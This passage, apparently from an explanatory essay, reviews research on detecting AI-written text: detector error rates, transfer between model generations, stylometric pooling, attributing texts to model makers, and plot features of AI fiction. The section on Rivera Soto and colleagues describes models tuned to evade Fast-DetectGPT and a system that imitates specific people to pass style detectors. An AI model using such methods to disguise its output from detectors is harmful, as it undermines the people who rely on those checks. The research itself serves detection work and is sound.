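The detection rates are below the accuracies vendors advertise, which *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists as 99.98% for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. The low false-positive rates agree better with other tests. Neither detector flagged any of the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources* (2026), although a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would also flag none in a sample of 200 about one time in twenty.

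Some detectors and labels wrongly flag human text more often. Anand and colleagues found that a third commercial detector, Originality.ai, caught more AI text but also flagged more human text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts as AI.

A flag from Pangram is therefore strong evidence that a model wrote the text, but the absence of a flag may mean little. Suppose 200 of 1,000 abstracts are rewrites. If GPT-5 wrote them, Pangram 3.3.2 misses about 13, so an unflagged abstract has a 1.6% chance of being a rewrite. If Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026, wrote them, Pangram misses about 160, and the chance is 17%, only slightly below the initial 20%.

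Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own classifiers to find out why the results vary so much. Classifiers trained on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the next model's rewrites, but they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Changes in the telltale signs between models thus affect software as well as readers.

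### Machine authorship or assistant training

Detectors usually classify base-model text as human, and Pangram flagged only 3% of the excerpts by models fine-tuned on one author's books. Xu and colleagues conclude that detectors respond to traces of instruction tuning and to the surrounding text more than to any constant property of machine-written text.

No detector seems to have found a mark common to all machine writing, but "instruction tuning" is too broad a description of what detectors do recognise. All 23 model versions in Nakajima and Mizuno's study were assistants, yet a classifier trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught only 0.2% of GPT-5.4's. Classifiers trained on three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. But a classifier trained on GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a model from another company but the same period. A detector seems to learn the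 habits of the assistants in its training data, and other assistants from the same period seem to share many of those habits.

A detector could presumably be trained to recognise the habits of fine-tuned models too. The classifiers that Dawkins and colleagues trained on fine-tuned models' tweets still did much better than guessing. If a fine-tuned model's text passes a detector, it has therefore lost the marks of familiar assistants, but it doesn't necessarily resemble a person's writing, since a base model's overwrought fiction can pass as well.

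Post-training can also make a model a worse judge of such texts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models with 4 to 12 billion weights, before and after post-training, whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Laubrock's measure, d′, is roughly the distance between a model's average answers for human and AI texts, in standard deviations. It is 0 if the model can't tell them apart, and negative if the model considers the human texts more AI-like.

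With the same prompt, d′ was lower after post-training in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change was −0.34. A model with a d′ of 0 before post-training has a 50% chance of rating a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one. A drop of 0.34 reduces that chance to about 41%. Where developers had published checkpoints, most of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

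The models still had the information they needed. Simple classifiers that used the models' activations separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages and 3.70 for the summaries. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed how the models turned this information into an answer.

The finding doesn't extend to the best current assistants, at least for longer English texts. In a sample of 860 documents used by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 judged who wrote the prose with 94% accuracy, compared with 55% for GPT-4o from 2024. Both models are assistants, so post-training doesn't necessarily leave a model unable to recognise AI prose. Very short texts may still be difficult. In Laubrock's pilot study, GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of the German chat messages it had written, and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 14% of its own.

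### Style over many texts

A model can escape a detector while keeping its style. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) studied three small open models tuned to look human to Fast-DetectGPT, which detects AI text by its predictability. They then tested the models' Reddit comments with other detectors. Their stylometric detector uses embeddings that reflect an author's style to measure how closely a comment resembles 100 examples by the model before tuning. A control compared comments with the same examples by meaning. The scores are again the chance that a detector ranks a random model-written text as more AI-like than a random human one.

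| Detector | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, the target | 65% | 35% |
| Binoculars | 66% | 34% |
| Comparison by meaning | 67% | 66% |
| Comparison by style | 97% | 96% |

Having examples of the model's earlier writing is an advantage that the two predictability methods lacked. This advantage can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison by meaning had the same examples and did much worse. The result shows that tuning a model to pass one detector changes the features that detector measures but leaves most of the style intact.

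The team also built a system to imitate particular people, and its texts did pass the stylometric detectors when scored individually. Averaging the scores of several texts revealed the difference from human writing again. Five blog posts were enough, but Reddit comments, the kind of text the system had learned from, still passed when the team averaged up to about 50.

Averaging works because random differences between texts tend to cancel, while a consistent difference remains. Suppose a style score varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1, and a model's texts score 0.3 higher than people's on average. The mean score of n independent texts has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the 0.3 gap equals 0.3√n of these smaller standard deviations. The third column of the table is based on a threshold halfway between the two averages and equal numbers of human and model sources. The last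 column uses a stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of people.

| Texts pooled | Gap in standard deviations | Verdicts that are right | Model sources caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 56% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 68% | 8% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 77% | 20% |
| 100 | 3 | 93% | 75% |
| 400 | 6 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

This calculation treats all people as having the same average score, but writers have lasting habits that shift their personal averages. If those averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 31% of writers will be on the model's side of the halfway point, however many of their texts we pool. A test that ignores this variation would misclassify their writing as the model's with high confidence. It is safer to compare a writer with their own earlier work, or to set the threshold by the spread between authors.

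Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend pooling texts where institutions already hold several by the same person, as schools and online platforms do. Pooling is also the right test for a remedy meant to make a model's writing human-like in general. Studies of fine-tuning have mostly judged one text at a time, so they can't show whether the prose would still pass as human when many texts are judged together.

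A single text can be enough to identify the company whose model wrote it. Desai and colleagues asked chatbots to name the model behind a text without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 5.5 and two other chatbots attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, although one of the three, Fable 5.2, had correctly attributed 93% of those by the earlier Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot. The team considers this consistent with reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, which would fit the evidence that student models inherit their teachers' sentence patterns. Some of the attributions to Claude may just be guesses at a familiar name, but the chatbots also noted more of Claude's traits, such as its dry wit, in K3's texts than in those of earlier Kimi models.

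People can be just as identifiable from their writing. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 conference that never published them. The subject matter probably helped, and the model did best with people whose writing it had seen often. Under a strict standard, prose passes as human only if it could be attributed to a particular person. Text from models prompted to imitate someone has mostly failed such tests.

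### Plot and theme

Features other than the prose can also reveal that AI wrote a story. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can recognise AI fiction from its plot, characters and themes alone. They took 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a writing prompt from each. Five models then each wrote a story for every prompt, averaging about 5,000 words.

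GPT-5.1 compared a sample of the stories and proposed features on which they differed, such as how often a story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash recorded these features for all the stories, and people who checked a small sample mostly agreed with it. A classifier trained on only the 257 features that don't concern style scored 93.2% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed AI stories and false alarms. Adding the style features raised this only to 96.0%. Classifiers trained on the full text reached 99.7% or more, so AI stories are still easier to identify by their prose.

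| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Physical sensations convey emotion | 38% | 81% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |
| The narrator addresses the reader | 28% | 7% |

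No one can tell that a model wrote a story from any one of these features, since the narrator explains the theme in half of the human stories too. The human stories were also by authors good enough for an anthology, and amateurs may well write tidier, more moralising ones. But the models' stories were more alike in these choices than the human stories were.

The pattern remains even after the sentences are improved. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the clichés, purple prose and redundant explanations in 278 of its own stories, and the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a model in 98% of these stories, while correctly judging that people had written the prose. Other chatbots did less well, and Gemini 4 Argon recognised only 30%. The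 sample probably contained only about 50 such stories.

A fine-tuned model could therefore write sentences that pass for a novelist's and still construct the story as a chatbot would. None of the fine-tuning studies described here has tested this with StoryScope's features. In the experiment on author fine-tuning, the prompt supplied the events, so the models had little plot to invent. Zierstek and colleagues came closer by testing a model trained on whole novels, but they tested it on a first chapter, which can't show how a plot resolves or whether the narrator ends by explaining it. A direct test would compare human stories with ones that fine-tuned models had invented and finished themselves.
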